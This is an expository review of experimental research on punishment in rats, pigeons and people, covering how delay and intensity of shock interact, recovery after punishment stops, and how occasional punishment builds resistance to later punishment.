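A stronger shock can make up for a delay. Cohen (1968), in *Punishment: The Interactive Effects of Delay and Intensity of Shock*, varied the delay and strength of shocks in rats that pressed a lever for a reward. When the shock was immediate, about 0.2 milliamperes was enough to reduce pressing substantially. When it came 7, 14 or 28 seconds later, the rats needed about 0.5 milliamperes or more. As the shock got stronger, some rats gradually pressed less, while others changed abruptly at a certain strength. An experimenter who tested only one strength might have concluded that delayed punishment doesn't work, if the shock was 0.3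 milliamperes, or that delay hardly matters, if it was much stronger.

Cohen compared these figures with a 1961 experiment by Annau and Kamin, in which shocks did not depend on what the rat did. Those shocks had to reach 0.49 milliamperes to suppress responding for a reward. Church notes that 0.28 milliamperes was too weak to do this, though it was strong enough to work as a punisher. So when punishment was delayed by seven seconds, the shock had to be about as strong as one that did not depend on pressing.

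### Wrong link or smaller cost?

Delay could weaken punishment in two ways. First, the animal may link the shock to the wrong thing. A rat that is shocked ten seconds after pressing a lever has meanwhile eaten a pellet, sniffed the tray and turned around. It may come to fear the tray, or the whole box, without learning that pressing the lever brings the shock.

The other possibility is that the animal learns the link perfectly well, but a later shock counts for less when it decides whether to press. This is called delay discounting, and it is familiar from research on rewards, where people and animals often choose a small reward now over a larger one later. A common formula for the discounted cost is a hyperbola:

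cost now = *S* / (1 + *kD*)

Here *S* is how bad the punisher would be if it came immediately, *D* is the delay, and *k* is how quickly the cost shrinks with time. To take some purely illustrative numbers, suppose that a response earns an immediate reward worth 3, that the punisher has an *S* of 6, and that *k* is 0.1 per second. The net value of responding is then

3 − 6 / (1 + 0.1*D*)

With no delay, the net value is −3, so the animal should not respond. At 10 seconds it is 0, and at 20 seconds it is +1, so at 20 seconds the animal should respond even though it knows exactly what punishment is coming.

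On a hyperbolic curve, a punishment's effect might fall from 6 to 3 over the first ten seconds of delay, but only from 3 to 2 over the next ten. An exponential curve, which machine-learning systems usually apply to later penalties, would halve the effect every ten seconds. Some evidence favors a curve like the hyperbola. *Discounting of Future Rewards and Punishments in Rats* (Zech, Schäble and Kalenscher, 2022) cites a 2012 experiment by Woolverton and colleagues in which monkeys received unpleasant injections of histamine for taking cocaine. The injections became less effective the longer they were delayed, and a hyperbolic type of curve described the decline well.

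Cohen's results are harder to explain by discounting alone. Suppose for simplicity that a shock twice as strong is twice as bad. If discounting raised the necessary current from 0.2 milliamperes with no delay to 0.5 at seven seconds, *k* must be about 0.21, and the rats should have needed 0.8 milliamperes at 14 seconds and 1.4 at 28. But about 0.5 was enough at all three delays.

The calculation is rough. The effect of shock weakened somewhat as the delay grew, and a shock's badness may rise faster than its current, which would make the predicted differences smaller. But the necessary strength levels off near 0.5 milliamperes, which fits the wrong-link explanation better. After seven seconds or more, the rats may have largely lost the connection between pressing and shock, so that a shock suppressed pressing only if it was strong enough to frighten them generally.

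### Rats that tolerate shock

Animals also differ greatly in how much a delay affects them. In *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior* (Solinas, Lardeux and colleagues, 2024), 48 male rats could decide how much shock to accept for sugar pellets. Every press brought a pellet. The first two presses brought no shock, the next two each brought a 0.05-second shock, and the shocks lengthened after every two presses, up to 0.71 seconds. If a rat stopped for five minutes, the series restarted with no shock.

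The rats pressed about 22 times when the shocks were immediate, 48 times when they came after six seconds, and 51 times when they came after 12. A three-second delay made no significant difference overall. A rat that makes 22 presses without a long break receives shocks lasting up to 0.18 seconds, and one that makes 51 receives shocks of the maximum length.

Solinas and colleagues then divided the rats into a sensitive half and a resistant half, based on how much immediate shock they had accepted. The resistant rats accepted more shock when it was delayed by just three seconds, while the sensitive rats did so only when the delay reached 12 seconds. The researchers concluded that resistant rats also discount later punishment more steeply.

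Resistant rats don't necessarily discount delayed shocks more steeply just because their tolerance rises more with delay. Suppose a rat keeps pressing as long as the discounted intensity of the shock doesn't exceed a limit *L*. The strongest shock it will accept is then *L*(1 + *kD*), where *k* is its discount rate and *D* is the delay in seconds. If *k* is 0.1 for every rat, a ten-second delay doubles the shock each will accept. A timid rat's tolerance would rise from 1 to 2 and a bold rat's from 4 to 8, so the bold rat's would rise four times as much even though both discount at the same rate. To show that resistant rats discount more steeply, the researchers would have to compare proportional increases.

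The sensitive rats also pressed less in the next day's session, which had no shocks, and the size of this drop did not depend on the delay. If the drop measures fear of the box, the delayed shocks frightened these rats as much as the immediate ones. Delay would then weaken something more specific than fear, either the link between pressing and shock or the weight the rat gives to an expected shock. The two halves did not differ in pain sensitivity, at least when Solinas and colleagues tested them on a hot plate.

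### Signals and instructions

A signal that fills the gap between a press and its shock doesn't make the shock come any sooner. If it makes the punishment more effective, the delay itself can't be the whole problem. Fleishman, Tedford and Perkins (1970), in *The effect of delay of punishment on choice behavior*, tried this with 24 rats that could press either of two bars for a reward, which came 30 seconds later. During 120 test trials, pressing the bar that a rat preferred also brought a shock. There were four groups:

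- One group received the shock immediately.
- Another received it 24 seconds after the press.
- A third received it after 24 seconds, with a signal between the press and the shock.
- The last group had the same signal and delay, and had also experienced the signal followed by shock 40 times before the test.

The rats with the unsignaled delay moved away from their preferred bar significantly less than the others. The other three groups behaved almost identically, so the signal restored nearly all of the effect that the delay had removed. With so few rats, however, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between signaled delayed shock and immediate shock.

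On the wrong-link explanation, the signal helps because the rat can connect pressing with the signal and the signal with the shock. Discounting can plausibly explain the effect too. A signal for shock soon becomes unpleasant in itself, and it starts right after the press, so part of the punishment is no longer delayed. If so, the rats that had experienced the signal with shock before the test should have had an advantage, because they already found the signal unpleasant. They had none, but 120 trials may have been enough for the other group to catch up.

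An instruction is a better test because it can explain the link between the response and the punisher without adding anything unpleasant after the response. Trenholme and Baron (1975), in *Immediate and Delayed Punishment of Human Behavior by Loss of Reinforcement*, found that delay made punishment less effective in students, but that either an immediate noise after the response or an instruction removed this disadvantage. The instruction did not shorten the delay, so the students apparently cared about a late punisher once they knew what caused it. This is unsurprising for such short delays, since few adults would think a loss much less serious because it came half a minute later. Over months or years, people might discount the loss more, and an explanation might help less.

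*When punishment strikes late* reports an experiment in which people could punish one another for contributing too little to a group, but the punishment took effect five rounds later. It still greatly increased cooperation. However, the gains justified the cost only when the punishment a person received was obviously linked to that person's past contributions.

*Increasing the suppressive effect of delayed punishers* (Meindl and Casey, 2012) reviews practical ways to strengthen late punishers. Adults face the same problem when they play back a recording of a child's misbehavior before a delayed reprimand.

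### One safe pellet, or three pellets and a shock

Researchers can study discounting directly only in animals that know the consequences of each choice. In *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting*, Liley, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) trained ten male and ten female rats for about a month on a choice between two levers. One lever gave a single food pellet, and the other gave three pellets and a 0.35-milliampere foot shock. The food always came immediately, but the delay before the shock increased during each session, from 0 to 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The last part of each session had no shocks.

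Each part began with two trials with only one lever available, so that the rats could sample both options under the current delay. They then had ten free choices. Liley and colleagues lengthened the pause after a safe choice to match the shock delay, so a rat could not reach the next trial sooner by choosing the single pellet. The table shows how often the rats chose the three pellets.

| Delay before the shock | Males | Females |
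|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 9% |
| 4 seconds | 29% | 24% |
| 8 seconds | 43% | 33% |
| 12 seconds | 61% | 36% |
| 16 seconds | 79% | 42% |
| No shock | 83% | 45% |

When the delay reached 16 seconds, the shock had almost no effect on the males' choices, although it was as strong as before. They chose the punished lever almost as often as they did when it brought no shock.

Liley and colleagues think the rats did notice the connection between the lever and the shock, because they moved around less after pressing the punished lever than during the same period after a safe choice. Rats often freeze when they expect a shock. The evidence isn't conclusive, since rats also move less while eating, and three pellets take longer to eat than one. The rats might also have become afraid only when the third pellet arrived, which would be too late to affect their choice. But with weeks of practice and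 regular forced trials, these rats had a far better chance to learn the connection than Cohen's or Fleishman's did.

Liley and colleagues conclude that females discount delayed punishment less than males. The sexes differed significantly only at 16 seconds and in the part with no shock. The second difference weakens this conclusion, because females chose the larger reward less than half the time even when there was no punishment to discount. Before the shocks began, they had preferred three pellets to one as strongly as males did.

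Three of the ten females never chose the large reward, even when it was safe, so the other seven must have chosen it about 59% of the time when the shock was delayed 16 seconds and 64% when there was no shock. At 16 seconds, both sexes had almost returned to their own safe rates, with males at 95% of theirs and females at 92%. At eight seconds, males were at only 52% and females at 73%. So the females may not have discounted the delayed shock less than the males did. Some of them seem to have learned to avoid the lever altogether and then could not discover that it had become safe.

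A later experiment supports this interpretation. In *Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex and Basolateral Amygdala Regulate Sensitivity to Delayed Punishment* (Liley, Gabriel and Simon, 2022), females needed about 43 training sessions to reach stable choices when each session began with immediate shocks, compared with about 16 for males. When the sessions began with no shock and the delays then got shorter, both sexes needed about 30. Several females never finished training because they would not choose the large reward even when the shock was extremely weak. Among the rats that finished, males and females made similar choices, with shock strength adjusted to each animal.

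In the 2019 experiment, longer delays always came later in the session, when the rats had eaten more and had been in the box longer. Rats trained in the reversed order gradually abandoned the large reward as the shock moved closer, so the effect of delay does not depend on the order.

#### Adding a light

In the 2019 experiment, Liley and colleagues also gave the same rats ten days with a light that stayed on from when they pressed the punished lever until the shock. Both sexes chose that lever less often than before. This looks like the result of the 1970 signal experiment, but it is weaker evidence. The light was never on when the shock was immediate, so it should have reduced choices of the lever only when there was a delay. The researchers found no significant sign that its effect varied across the session in this way. Every rat was also tested without the light first, so additional training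 could explain some of the change.

How much a rat discounted delayed shock was almost uncorrelated with how much it discounted delayed food, although 17 rats are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Liley and colleagues took this as a sign that the two involve different processes. People who strongly prefer immediate rewards may therefore not be the same people who ignore delayed punishment.

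#### Switching off parts of the brain

In the 2022 experiments, Liley and colleagues used drugs to temporarily inactivate one of two brain regions. One was the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which helps animals weigh rewards against drawbacks. In 12 rats, inactivating it made them choose three pellets about 37 percentage points less often when the shock came after 16 seconds, but had no clear effect when the shock came within eight seconds. In 14 rats tested with the delays in reverse order, inactivation again reduced this choice at 16 seconds, by about 26 points, but the overall effect was not significant.

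Liley and colleagues use this result to argue against the wrong-link explanation. Other research suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex helps animals anticipate outcomes. If rats accepted a late shock because they did not expect it, inactivating this region should have made them accept it even more often, but they accepted it less often.

The argument depends on what the region was doing in this task, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the drugs affected how the rats judged the delayed shock or how they weighed it against the food. Choice of the three pellets also fell by about 22 points when there was no shock, which was not statistically significant but is large enough to leave some doubt that the effect was specific to punishment.

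The evidence is weaker for the other region, the basolateral amygdala, which is involved in learning about unpleasant events. Inactivating it reduced choice of the large reward by 24 points at the 16-second delay, but also by 19 points when there was no shock, and both drops were significant. When the delays came in reverse order, inactivation had no effect.

### Does waiting make a shock worse?

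Many people prefer to get unpleasant things over with, although discounting implies that they should want to delay them as long as possible. Zech and colleagues give the example of choosing an early dental appointment over a later one, and cite an experiment in which people accepted a stronger shock to avoid waiting for a weaker one. In 1987, the economist George Loewenstein attributed such choices to dread, meaning that although a future event counts for less, waiting for it is unpleasant.

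A simple way to add dread to the earlier formula is to charge a fixed amount *c* for every second of waiting:

total cost = *S* / (1 + *kD*) + *cD*

With the same illustrative values for *S* and *k*, and *c* at 0.1, an immediate punisher has an aversive value of 6. A delay of 10 or 20 seconds lowers this to 4. At 50 seconds it is back to 6, and longer delays make the punisher worse than an immediate one. If *c* is 0.6 or more, any delay makes the punisher worse.

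Kamin and Cohen found that delayed punishment suppressed rats' behavior less than immediate punishment did, so dread cannot have outweighed the effects of delay in their experiments. But an animal can only dread a shock it expects. This may be another reason why signals help, because a rat that sees the signal after pressing spends the whole delay expecting the shock.

Zech and colleagues tested discounting against dread in three experiments, each with a separate group of male rats in a T-shaped maze. Both arms led to the same amount of food and the same shock, and only the timing differed.

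| Rats | One arm | Other arm | Chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Shock at 1 s, food at 21 s | Shock at 20 s, food at 21 s | 55% |
| 20 | Shock at 1 s, food at 2 s | Shock at 20 s, food at 21 s | 52% |
| 21 | Shock at 1 s, food at 2 s | Shock at 1 s, food at 21 s | 45% |

In the first experiment, the rats preferred the early shock, which fits dread but not discounting. However, rats can predict more accurately when an early shock will come, and may prefer it because they can brace themselves. In the second, dread and the ordinary preference for early food should both have favored the first arm, but the rats showed no significant preference. In the third, both theories predicted that the rats would choose the early food, but they preferred to wait 19 seconds longer for it.

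Zech and colleagues suggest that a shock makes food less rewarding when the food comes soon after it. In the first and third experiments, the rats preferred the arm with the longer gap between shock and food, and in the second the gaps were equal. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. The preferences were also very small, though having to relearn which arm was which in almost every session may have hidden stronger ones.

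The idea could also explain why two older experiments had opposite results. In 1959, Knapp, Kause and Perkins found that rats preferred early shocks to late ones, and in 1978 Deluty found the reverse. Knapp and colleagues gave the food after the shock, whereas Deluty gave it at the start of the trial. In both cases, the rats chose the shock further from the food.

The same explanation might apply to the choice between one pellet and three. When the shock was immediate, it came just as Liley's rats were getting their food. With a 16-second delay, they could eat without being shocked. They may have chosen three pellets more often because the shock no longer spoiled the food, rather than because they discounted the shock. Zech and colleagues make this point about a similar experiment by Rodríguez, Bouzas and Orduña.

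But the idea that shock spoils the food cannot explain the results of the experiment with two bars and a signal. In that experiment, the reward came 30 seconds after the press, so an immediate shock came 30 seconds before the reward and a delayed shock only six seconds before it. If closeness to the reward explained the effect, the delayed shock should have driven the rats away from their preferred bar more effectively, but without a signal it was less effective. The time between the response and the shock therefore matters in its own right, at least when no signal connects them.

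### When the punisher comes before the reward

The order of the punisher and the reward can matter, as well as the delay. *Suppression and recovery of a human response* describes an experiment in which people responded in order to see interesting pictures and also received shocks. Shocks during or after the pictures suppressed responding more than shocks before them. A delay gradient alone would suggest the opposite, because a shock that comes before the reward is usually closer to the response.

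One likely reason is that a shock can become a sign that a reward is coming, but only if it comes before the reward. Church discusses a 1934 experiment by Karl Muenzinger in which rats learned to choose between a black card and a white one. Rats that were shocked for *correct* choices learned faster than rats that were never shocked. The shock was unpleasant, but it also marked the choice that led to food.

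A shock during or after the reward may also become linked to the act of taking it. Church describes a 1950 experiment in which Lichtenstein shocked ten dogs when they began to eat. They stopped eating after an average of fewer than two shocks and did not eat again in the same apparatus on the next three days. Lichtenstein shocked three other dogs when the food appeared, before they started to eat, and they did not stop eating. Church suggests that such a dog may be afraid of the food but not of eating it. However, the shock in the second procedure also did not depend on eating, so the two procedures differed in more than the order of events.

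Zech and colleagues' rats seem to be an exception, because they avoided the arm where food came right after a shock. If the shock had become a welcome sign of food, they should have preferred that arm. But food followed the shock in both arms, so the shock could indicate only when food would come, not whether it would. Muenzinger's rats could use the shock to tell a correct choice from a wrong one, which made it a much more useful sign.

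## What happens when punishment stops

The claim that punishment works only briefly can refer to two kinds of recovery. A response may return while punishment continues, as when a pigeon resumes pecking despite a mild shock, or after punishment ends, as when a rat resumes pressing a lever once the shocks stop. Both are common when the punisher is mild. When it is strong, responding may stay low long after the last shock.

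### A slap on the paw

The best-known evidence that punishment's effect is temporary is an experiment Skinner published in 1938. Mayer and Carvalho Neto (2016) describe and repeat it in *A Systematic Replication of Skinner (1938) Using a Hot Air Blast*. Skinner trained eight hungry rats to press a lever for food on a fixed-interval four-minute schedule, then stopped the food for two two-hour sessions. For the first ten minutes of extinction, the lever slapped four of the rats on the forepaw whenever they pressed it.

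The slapped rats pressed less than the others during those ten minutes. When the slaps ended, their pressing rose abruptly, and by the end of the second session both groups had pressed about the same number of times. Skinner had reasoned that if punishment directly weakened the response, the punished rats should press fewer times in total. He concluded that the slaps had only caused emotional reactions that interfered with pressing, which returned as these reactions wore off.

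The total number of presses can hide a large difference during punishment, though, as the replication shows. Mayer and Carvalho Neto used six thirsty rats that pressed for water, and replaced the slap with a five-second blast of hot air from two hair dryers. During the ten minutes of punishment, the three punished rats averaged 14 presses and the three unpunished rats averaged 80. Over both sessions, the averages were 649 and 652.

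With only three punished rats, this apparently almost perfect compensation can't be distinguished from no compensation at all. The hot air had prevented only about 66 presses, a tenth of the total, while the rats' individual totals ranged from 451 to 836.

The punished rats pressed faster than the others in the 20 minutes after the blasts ended, which is better evidence for recovery. But they may not have been compensating for the earlier suppression. Extinction progresses as an animal presses without reward. By the end of the punishment period, the unpunished rats had done this about 80 times and the punished rats 14 times, so the punished rats were at an earlier stage of extinction.

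### Estes and compensatory recovery

Estes got a similar result with shock in the first of his 1944 experiments. *Efeitos Permanentes versus Temporários da Punição* (Silva, 2019) describes how 16 rats learned to press for food on Skinner's schedule and then had three one-hour sessions without food. Early in the first session, half of the rats received shocks for pressing, at most one every 30 seconds. The shocked rats immediately pressed much less, then recovered gradually after the shocks ended. By the end, their total number of presses, relative to their earlier pressing, was about the same as that of the other rats. Estes called this compensatory recovery.

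Estes's other experiments, which are less often cited for this purpose, show that recovery had limits. Church describes the shock in the first experiment as mild. When Estes used a severe shock for ten minutes, the rats made fewer presses before giving up but took just as long to give up. After an hour of severe punishment, they made fewer presses and also gave up sooner.

Estes still concluded from the recovery that punishment did more than speed up extinction. If shock and the loss of food both simply weakened the response, pressing should have kept falling after the shocks ended and never risen above that of unpunished rats. The rats also recovered less after stronger shocks. This counts against another explanation Estes considered, that the rats recovered because the box without shocks was more like the box in which they had learned to press. Removing a stronger shock is a bigger change,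 so under that explanation they should have recovered more.

In 1944, Estes preferred the explanation that the rats feared the place. If so, they should recover faster after spending time safely in the box, even without pressing. To test this, he shocked two groups for every press during ten minutes without food, then put one group back in the boxes for two one-hour periods with the levers removed. When the levers returned, this group recovered much faster than the group that had spent the time elsewhere. So recovery depended on experiencing the box without shock, not just on the passage of time.

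Another of Estes's experiments does not fairly test whether responding rises above the unpunished level after punishment. One punished group had one hour of training before the shocks, the same amount as the unpunished rats, but another had five. After punishment, the one-hour group rejoined the unpunished rats' curve, while the five-hour group exceeded it. Because of its extra training, the five-hour group might have pressed more than the unpunished rats even without the shocks.

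### When the punisher is strong

In 1967, Erling Boe and Russell Church tried to reproduce compensatory recovery with 60 rats and shocks of 0, 35, 50, 75, 120 or 220 volts. According to Silva, the rats received these shocks for pressing during 15 minutes of the first of nine one-hour extinction sessions, and no shocks after that. The rats that pressed least during punishment also recovered least. Even at 35 volts, the punished rats never caught up with the unpunished ones.

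Boe and Church suggested that the earlier punishers had been too weak or inconsistent. The force of Skinner's slap depended partly on how hard the rat pressed, and Estes had not specified the strength of his shock. Later experiments support this explanation. The table gives the average total presses in Mayer and Carvalho Neto's experiment, in a 2015 experiment by Figueira that Silva reviews, and in Silva's own shock experiment. Each experiment used punishment only near the start of extinction.

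| Experiment | Punisher | Punished rats | Unpunished rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and Carvalho Neto | Hot air, 10 minutes | 649 | 652 |
| Figueira | 1.0 mA shock, 10 minutes | 54 | 257 |
| Silva | 0.5 mA shock, 15 minutes | 130 | 302 |
| Silva | 1.0 mA shock, 15 minutes | 129 | 302 |

Silva's stronger shock reduced pressing more than the weaker one relative to each rat's training level, although the two look equally effective in the table. The rats that received the weaker shock, 0.5 milliamperes, had pressed less than the others even during training. When Silva expressed each rat's total as a percentage of its presses in the last training session, the median was 70% for unpunished rats, 59% for the weaker shock and 12% for the stronger one. Each group had only three rats, so the exact figures matter less than the general pattern, which agrees with Boe and Church's much larger experiment.

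The choice of measure also affects the hot-air result. Mayer and Carvalho Neto's punished rats had pressed more than the others during training, so an equal total was a smaller share of their earlier pressing. Silva notes that the punished rats did not fully recover on Boe and Church's measure.

Figueira also tested whether the lasting effect depended on the link between pressing and shock. Ten rats received a 1.0-milliampere shock for every press during the first ten minutes of extinction, and ten yoked partners received the same shocks whatever they were doing. Both groups pressed less at first. The punished rats' pressing did not recover over five hours of extinction, while the yoked rats' pressing came close to the level of unpunished rats. Church's objection to yoked controls applies here too.

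Hunt and Brady had found the opposite, but their unavoidable shocks came at the end of a signal. A signal that has preceded shock may stay frightening for a long time, whether or not pressing ever caused the shock.

The effects of severe punishment for eating can last even longer. Church describes a 1943 report by Jules Masserman on cats that received a brief air blast or shock as they ate. Most refused to eat in the apparatus for months, although they were very hungry and were no longer punished.

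### Recovery while punishment continues

In most of the lever-pressing experiments, the food had stopped, so pressing would eventually have died out anyway. Recovery during punishment is easier to study when food continues. Church reports that when Azrin's pigeons received a brief, moderate shock for every peck, they pecked less at first but returned to their old rate after a number of sessions.

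Rachlin examined this kind of recovery in *Recovery of responses during mild punishment* (1966). Pigeons pecked under two alternating conditions and received mild shocks for pecking in only one. Eventually they pecked equally fast in both, which might suggest that the shock no longer mattered to them.

Rachlin then stopped the food. When the shocks continued, the birds stopped pecking sooner in the condition with shocks, but when the shocks were removed too, they stopped sooner in the condition that had never had them. Keeping or removing the shock therefore still affected the birds, although their earlier pecking rates had not shown this.

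A second experiment had no punishment at first, then punishment in one condition, then in both, and finally only in the other condition. The birds recovered less in each successive cycle. If they had been getting used to the shock, they should have recovered more.

Mayer and Carvalho Neto summarize Rachlin's view that shock has two overlapping effects. Mild shock first causes a large drop in responding, which fades and occurs whether or not responding causes the shock. A second, steadier effect builds up gradually and depends on responding causing the shock. With intense shock, the first effect lasts longer and the second appears sooner, so responding may not appear to recover.

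Some milder punishers also produce no recovery. Brown and Kent (1965) used shocks of 0.2 and 0.4 milliamperes and found no recovery over 19 sessions when the shocks depended on responding, but partial recovery when they didn't. This fits Rachlin's distinction, since only the group punished for responding would have shown the steadier effect. Mayer and Carvalho Neto also cite a 2007 experiment in which hot air kept rats' responding about 90% below normal for 20 sessions.

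#### The temporary overshoot

When mild punishment ends while food continues, responding can rise above its original rate for a while. Church describes this increase in Azrin's pigeons, which were probably not making up for lost food, because they had already returned to their normal rate under punishment. He treats the increase as a contrast effect, in which animals respond more in one condition because a worse one came before it. Azrin, Holz and Hake reported a similar increase after fixed-ratio punishment.

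Responding does not always overshoot its old rate when punishment stops. Hunt and Brady's rats still pressed less than usual for some time after their shocks ended. The intensity of the punishment probably explains much of the difference. When mild punishment ends, responding is already at or near its old rate and may briefly exceed it. An animal that has been punished severely may respond too rarely to learn that the punishment has stopped.

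### Slower recovery after occasional punishment

Intermittent punishment usually suppresses behavior less than continuous punishment does, but its effects can last longer. Azrin, Holz and Hake (1963) and Camp, Raymond and Church (1966) found that responding returned more gradually after they withdrew shock if punishment had been intermittent.

The usual explanation is that the end of intermittent punishment is hard to notice. A rat shocked for every press learns something new from its first safe press, but a rat shocked for one press in ten has already made many safe presses and learns very little from another.

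A calculation shows how large the difference can be. If each response has a chance *p* of bringing a shock, the chance of making *k* responses in a row without a shock is

P(no shock in *k* responses) = (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose an animal concludes that punishment has stopped only after a run of unpunished responses that would happen less than 5% of the time if punishment were still in force. If every response had been punished, one unpunished response is enough. If half had been punished, the animal needs 5 in a row. It needs 29 if one in ten had been punished, and 149 if one in fifty had been.

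Any learner that adjusts to its experience faces the same problem, including rats and pigeons, which do not do this arithmetic. Rewards have a similar effect, called the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Responses rewarded only some of the time persist longer after rewards stop than responses rewarded every time.

The calculation counts responses, but the experiments usually measure time. An animal on intermittent punishment tends to respond faster, so it takes less time to get evidence that punishment has stopped. At 20 presses a minute, 29 presses take about a minute and a half. A rat that continuous punishment has reduced to one press every ten minutes may wait longer than that for its first unpunished press, and a rat that has stopped pressing may never find out. Intermittent punishment should therefore have its clearest advantage when the punisher is mild enough that animals punished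 continuously still respond.

Storms and Boroczi (1966), in *Effectiveness of fixed ratio punishment and durability of its effects*, tested rats with stronger punishment. They gave a 0.6-milliampere shock after every press, or after every second, fourth or eighth press, until all the rats stopped pressing. Two weeks later, some still did not press, including several that had been shocked only after every eighth press. Infrequent punishment can evidently have lasting effects, but this result doesn't show that they outlast those of continuous punishment.

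Research on signals for shock provides related evidence. In *Partial Reinforcement of a Conditioned Emotional Response*, Hilton (1967) gave rats a signal that was followed by shock either every time or only sometimes. After the shocks stopped, the signal suppressed lever pressing for longer in rats that had received shock only sometimes. The difference was larger if these rats had experienced a long block of signals without shock early in training. The explanation predicts this, because they had already learned that a long safe period could end. But the experiment is only a parallel to punishment, because the shocks followed a signal rather than a response.

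In the experiment with skin responses, suppression after the tones ended was weaker in people punished for every second response. This seems to show the opposite, but these people may also have been less suppressed during punishment. To compare the speed of recovery, we need to know how suppressed each group was to begin with as well as how often it responded afterwards.

### Shock as a sign that food has stopped

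The difficulty of noticing a change may also explain why Estes's rats started pressing again. They had first pressed for food without shocks, then received shocks without food, and finally received neither. In 1966, Azrin and Holz suggested that the shock had become a discriminative stimulus, a cue that signals what consequence a response will currently have. In this case, shock signaled that pressing would not bring food. When the shocks ended, the cue was gone, and the rats pressed again as they had when food was available.

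Holz and Azrin had already shown that shock could work as a cue. In a 1961 experiment that Church describes, pecking brought pigeons both food and shock in some sessions and neither in others. The researchers then stopped giving food altogether. The birds pecked far more when pecking brought shocks than when it didn't, even though the shock was strong enough that it had earlier halved their pecking. Presumably they had learned that food was available when there were shocks.

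But shock's role as a cue that food is unavailable explains only part of the recovery. In 1962, Holz and Azrin compared shock with a harmless green light that came on when a pigeon pecked. Both reduced pecking when they marked a period without food. Pecking then increased greatly after the period with shock but not after the one with the light, so something about the unpleasantness of the shock must have contributed to the increase.

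Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2022) tested the two explanations with rats in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*. One group received food without shock in the first phase, so shock first appeared when food disappeared, as in Estes's experiment. The other two groups received shock along with food from the start, so shock could not initially have been a cue that food was unavailable. All three groups then went through three phases without food.

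| Group | Phase 1, with food | Phase 2, no food | Phase 3, no food | Phase 4, no food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |
| B | Shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |
| C | Shock | No shock | Shock | No shock |

The researchers found some evidence that shock served as a cue in group A, but they attributed every other change in responding to the start or end of an unpleasant event. Group C is especially useful because its shocks and food ended together. If shock had worked only as a cue for food, removing it should have made these rats press less. Azrin and Holz's explanation therefore seems to cover part of what happened in Estes's experiment, but it doesn't account for recovery in general.

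Shahan and colleagues also reject the conclusion, which many people drew from Estes, that punishment must work differently from reward because its effects are temporary. They argue that it rests on a mistaken belief that reward strengthens a response directly. Pressing for food also fades when the food stops, and nobody takes this to mean that food was ineffective. Rachlin likewise thought reward and punishment were symmetrical, apart from the brief emotional effects of shock.

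The evidence that punishment's effects are temporary is strongest for mild punishers. Responding often recovers while mild punishment continues, usually returns after it ends, and sometimes temporarily exceeds its old rate. But Boe and Church's results and the later experiments with shock contradict the broader claim that punished behavior always comes back. Intermittent punishment probably slows recovery when the punisher is moderate, though it is less clear how long the delay lasts or whether it also occurs at high intensities.

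## How occasional punishment and reward build resistance to later punishment

Occasional reward makes a response last longer once rewards stop. This partial reinforcement extinction effect occurs in many species and conditions, as the review *Avian Emotions* notes. Occasional punishment can have a similar effect. When animals are occasionally shocked while they keep earning food, their responding can become harder to stop later, even when every response brings a shock.

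*Prolonged, unsignaled, inescapable shocks increase persistence in subsequent appetitive instrumental learning* (Chen and Amsel, 1977) gives a typical example of the effect of partial reward. Twenty of the rats in the study ran down a four-foot alley six times a day for eight days, with no shocks. Half found a food pellet every time, and the other half on three of the six runs. The food then stopped for six days. The rats that had always found food slowed down much sooner, often within a single day's six runs, and turned back more often before reaching the end.

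### Running into shock on every trial

*Specific and Nonspecific Transfer* (Haddad, 1976) reviews the experiments that tested whether punishment works the same way. In 1964, Brown and Wagner trained three groups of rats to run down an alley. One group always found food but was shocked on half of its runs, another found food on only half of its runs, and a control group always found food and was never shocked. Some rats from each group then received both food and shock on every run. The rats that had previously been shocked on half of their runs kept running longest.

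Banks reported a larger difference in 1966. After 75 runs with food alone, rats made 80 more, 30% of which brought a shock as well as food. Control rats also kept running for food, but received shocks in a different apparatus. When every run then brought both food and shock, the control rats stopped running by the sixth trial, while the rats previously shocked while running for food showed no sign of slowing down.

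Animals can have trouble noticing that occasional punishment has ended, but trouble noticing that it has become continuous can't explain much of Banks's result. If 30% of runs bring a shock at random, three runs in a row will all bring one less than 3% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027), so three or four shocked runs in a row are good evidence of a change. In 1967, Banks also found that the resistance persisted after a block of safe, rewarded runs between the two phases. After such a block, rats should easily notice the start of continuous shock.

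Banks and Torney again found greater resistance to continuous punishment in three experiments in 1969. But the protection was limited when Torney, in 1973, trained rats with occasional shocks of 0.32 milliamperes and tested them with shocks of 3 milliamperes, almost ten times as strong. Rats that had always found food during training were only slightly more resistant than rats with no experience of shock. Only rats trained with both occasional shocks and missing food resisted the strong shock significantly.

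Deur and Parke found a similar effect in children in 1970. Boys earned marbles for punching a padded doll. Some earned a marble every time, some earned one for half of their punches and nothing for the rest, and some earned one for half and heard an unpleasant buzzer for the rest. When the marbles later stopped, the boys who had heard the buzzer kept punching longest. They also tended to persist longest when the buzzer followed every punch. The difference between them and the boys who had received nothing for half of their punches suggests that the buzzer added to the effect of partial reward.

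### Getting used to the punisher

The simplest explanation is habituation, in which the reaction to a repeated event gradually weakens. A rat's first shock makes it jump, freeze or turn back. After a few dozen shocks it reacts less, so once punishment becomes continuous, each shock is a weaker punisher than it would be for a rat that had never been shocked.

If so, raising the intensity gradually should work especially well, because each new shock is only a little worse than one the animal already tolerates. In 1960, Neal Miller reported that rats given gradually stronger shocks as they ran for food kept running at an intensity that disrupted rats receiving it for the first time. Pigeons also kept pecking at very high intensities when experimenters raised the shock in small steps.

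This is a problem for procedures that measure resistance to punishment with rising shocks, such as the one Solinas and colleagues used. A rat that accepts long shocks in such a test may have been bold from the start or may have become bold during the test.

Two experiments suggest that rats learn more than to tolerate shock. Banks's control rats received shocks outside the alley, and these did not help them. If habituation alone were responsible, the location would not have mattered as long as the rats received enough shocks. In an experiment by Mellgren, Haddad, Dyck and Eckert, rats that had first learned to run away from shock later kept running longer when food stopped, but rats that had learned to escape shock by jumping did not. What the animal did about the shock evidently mattered.

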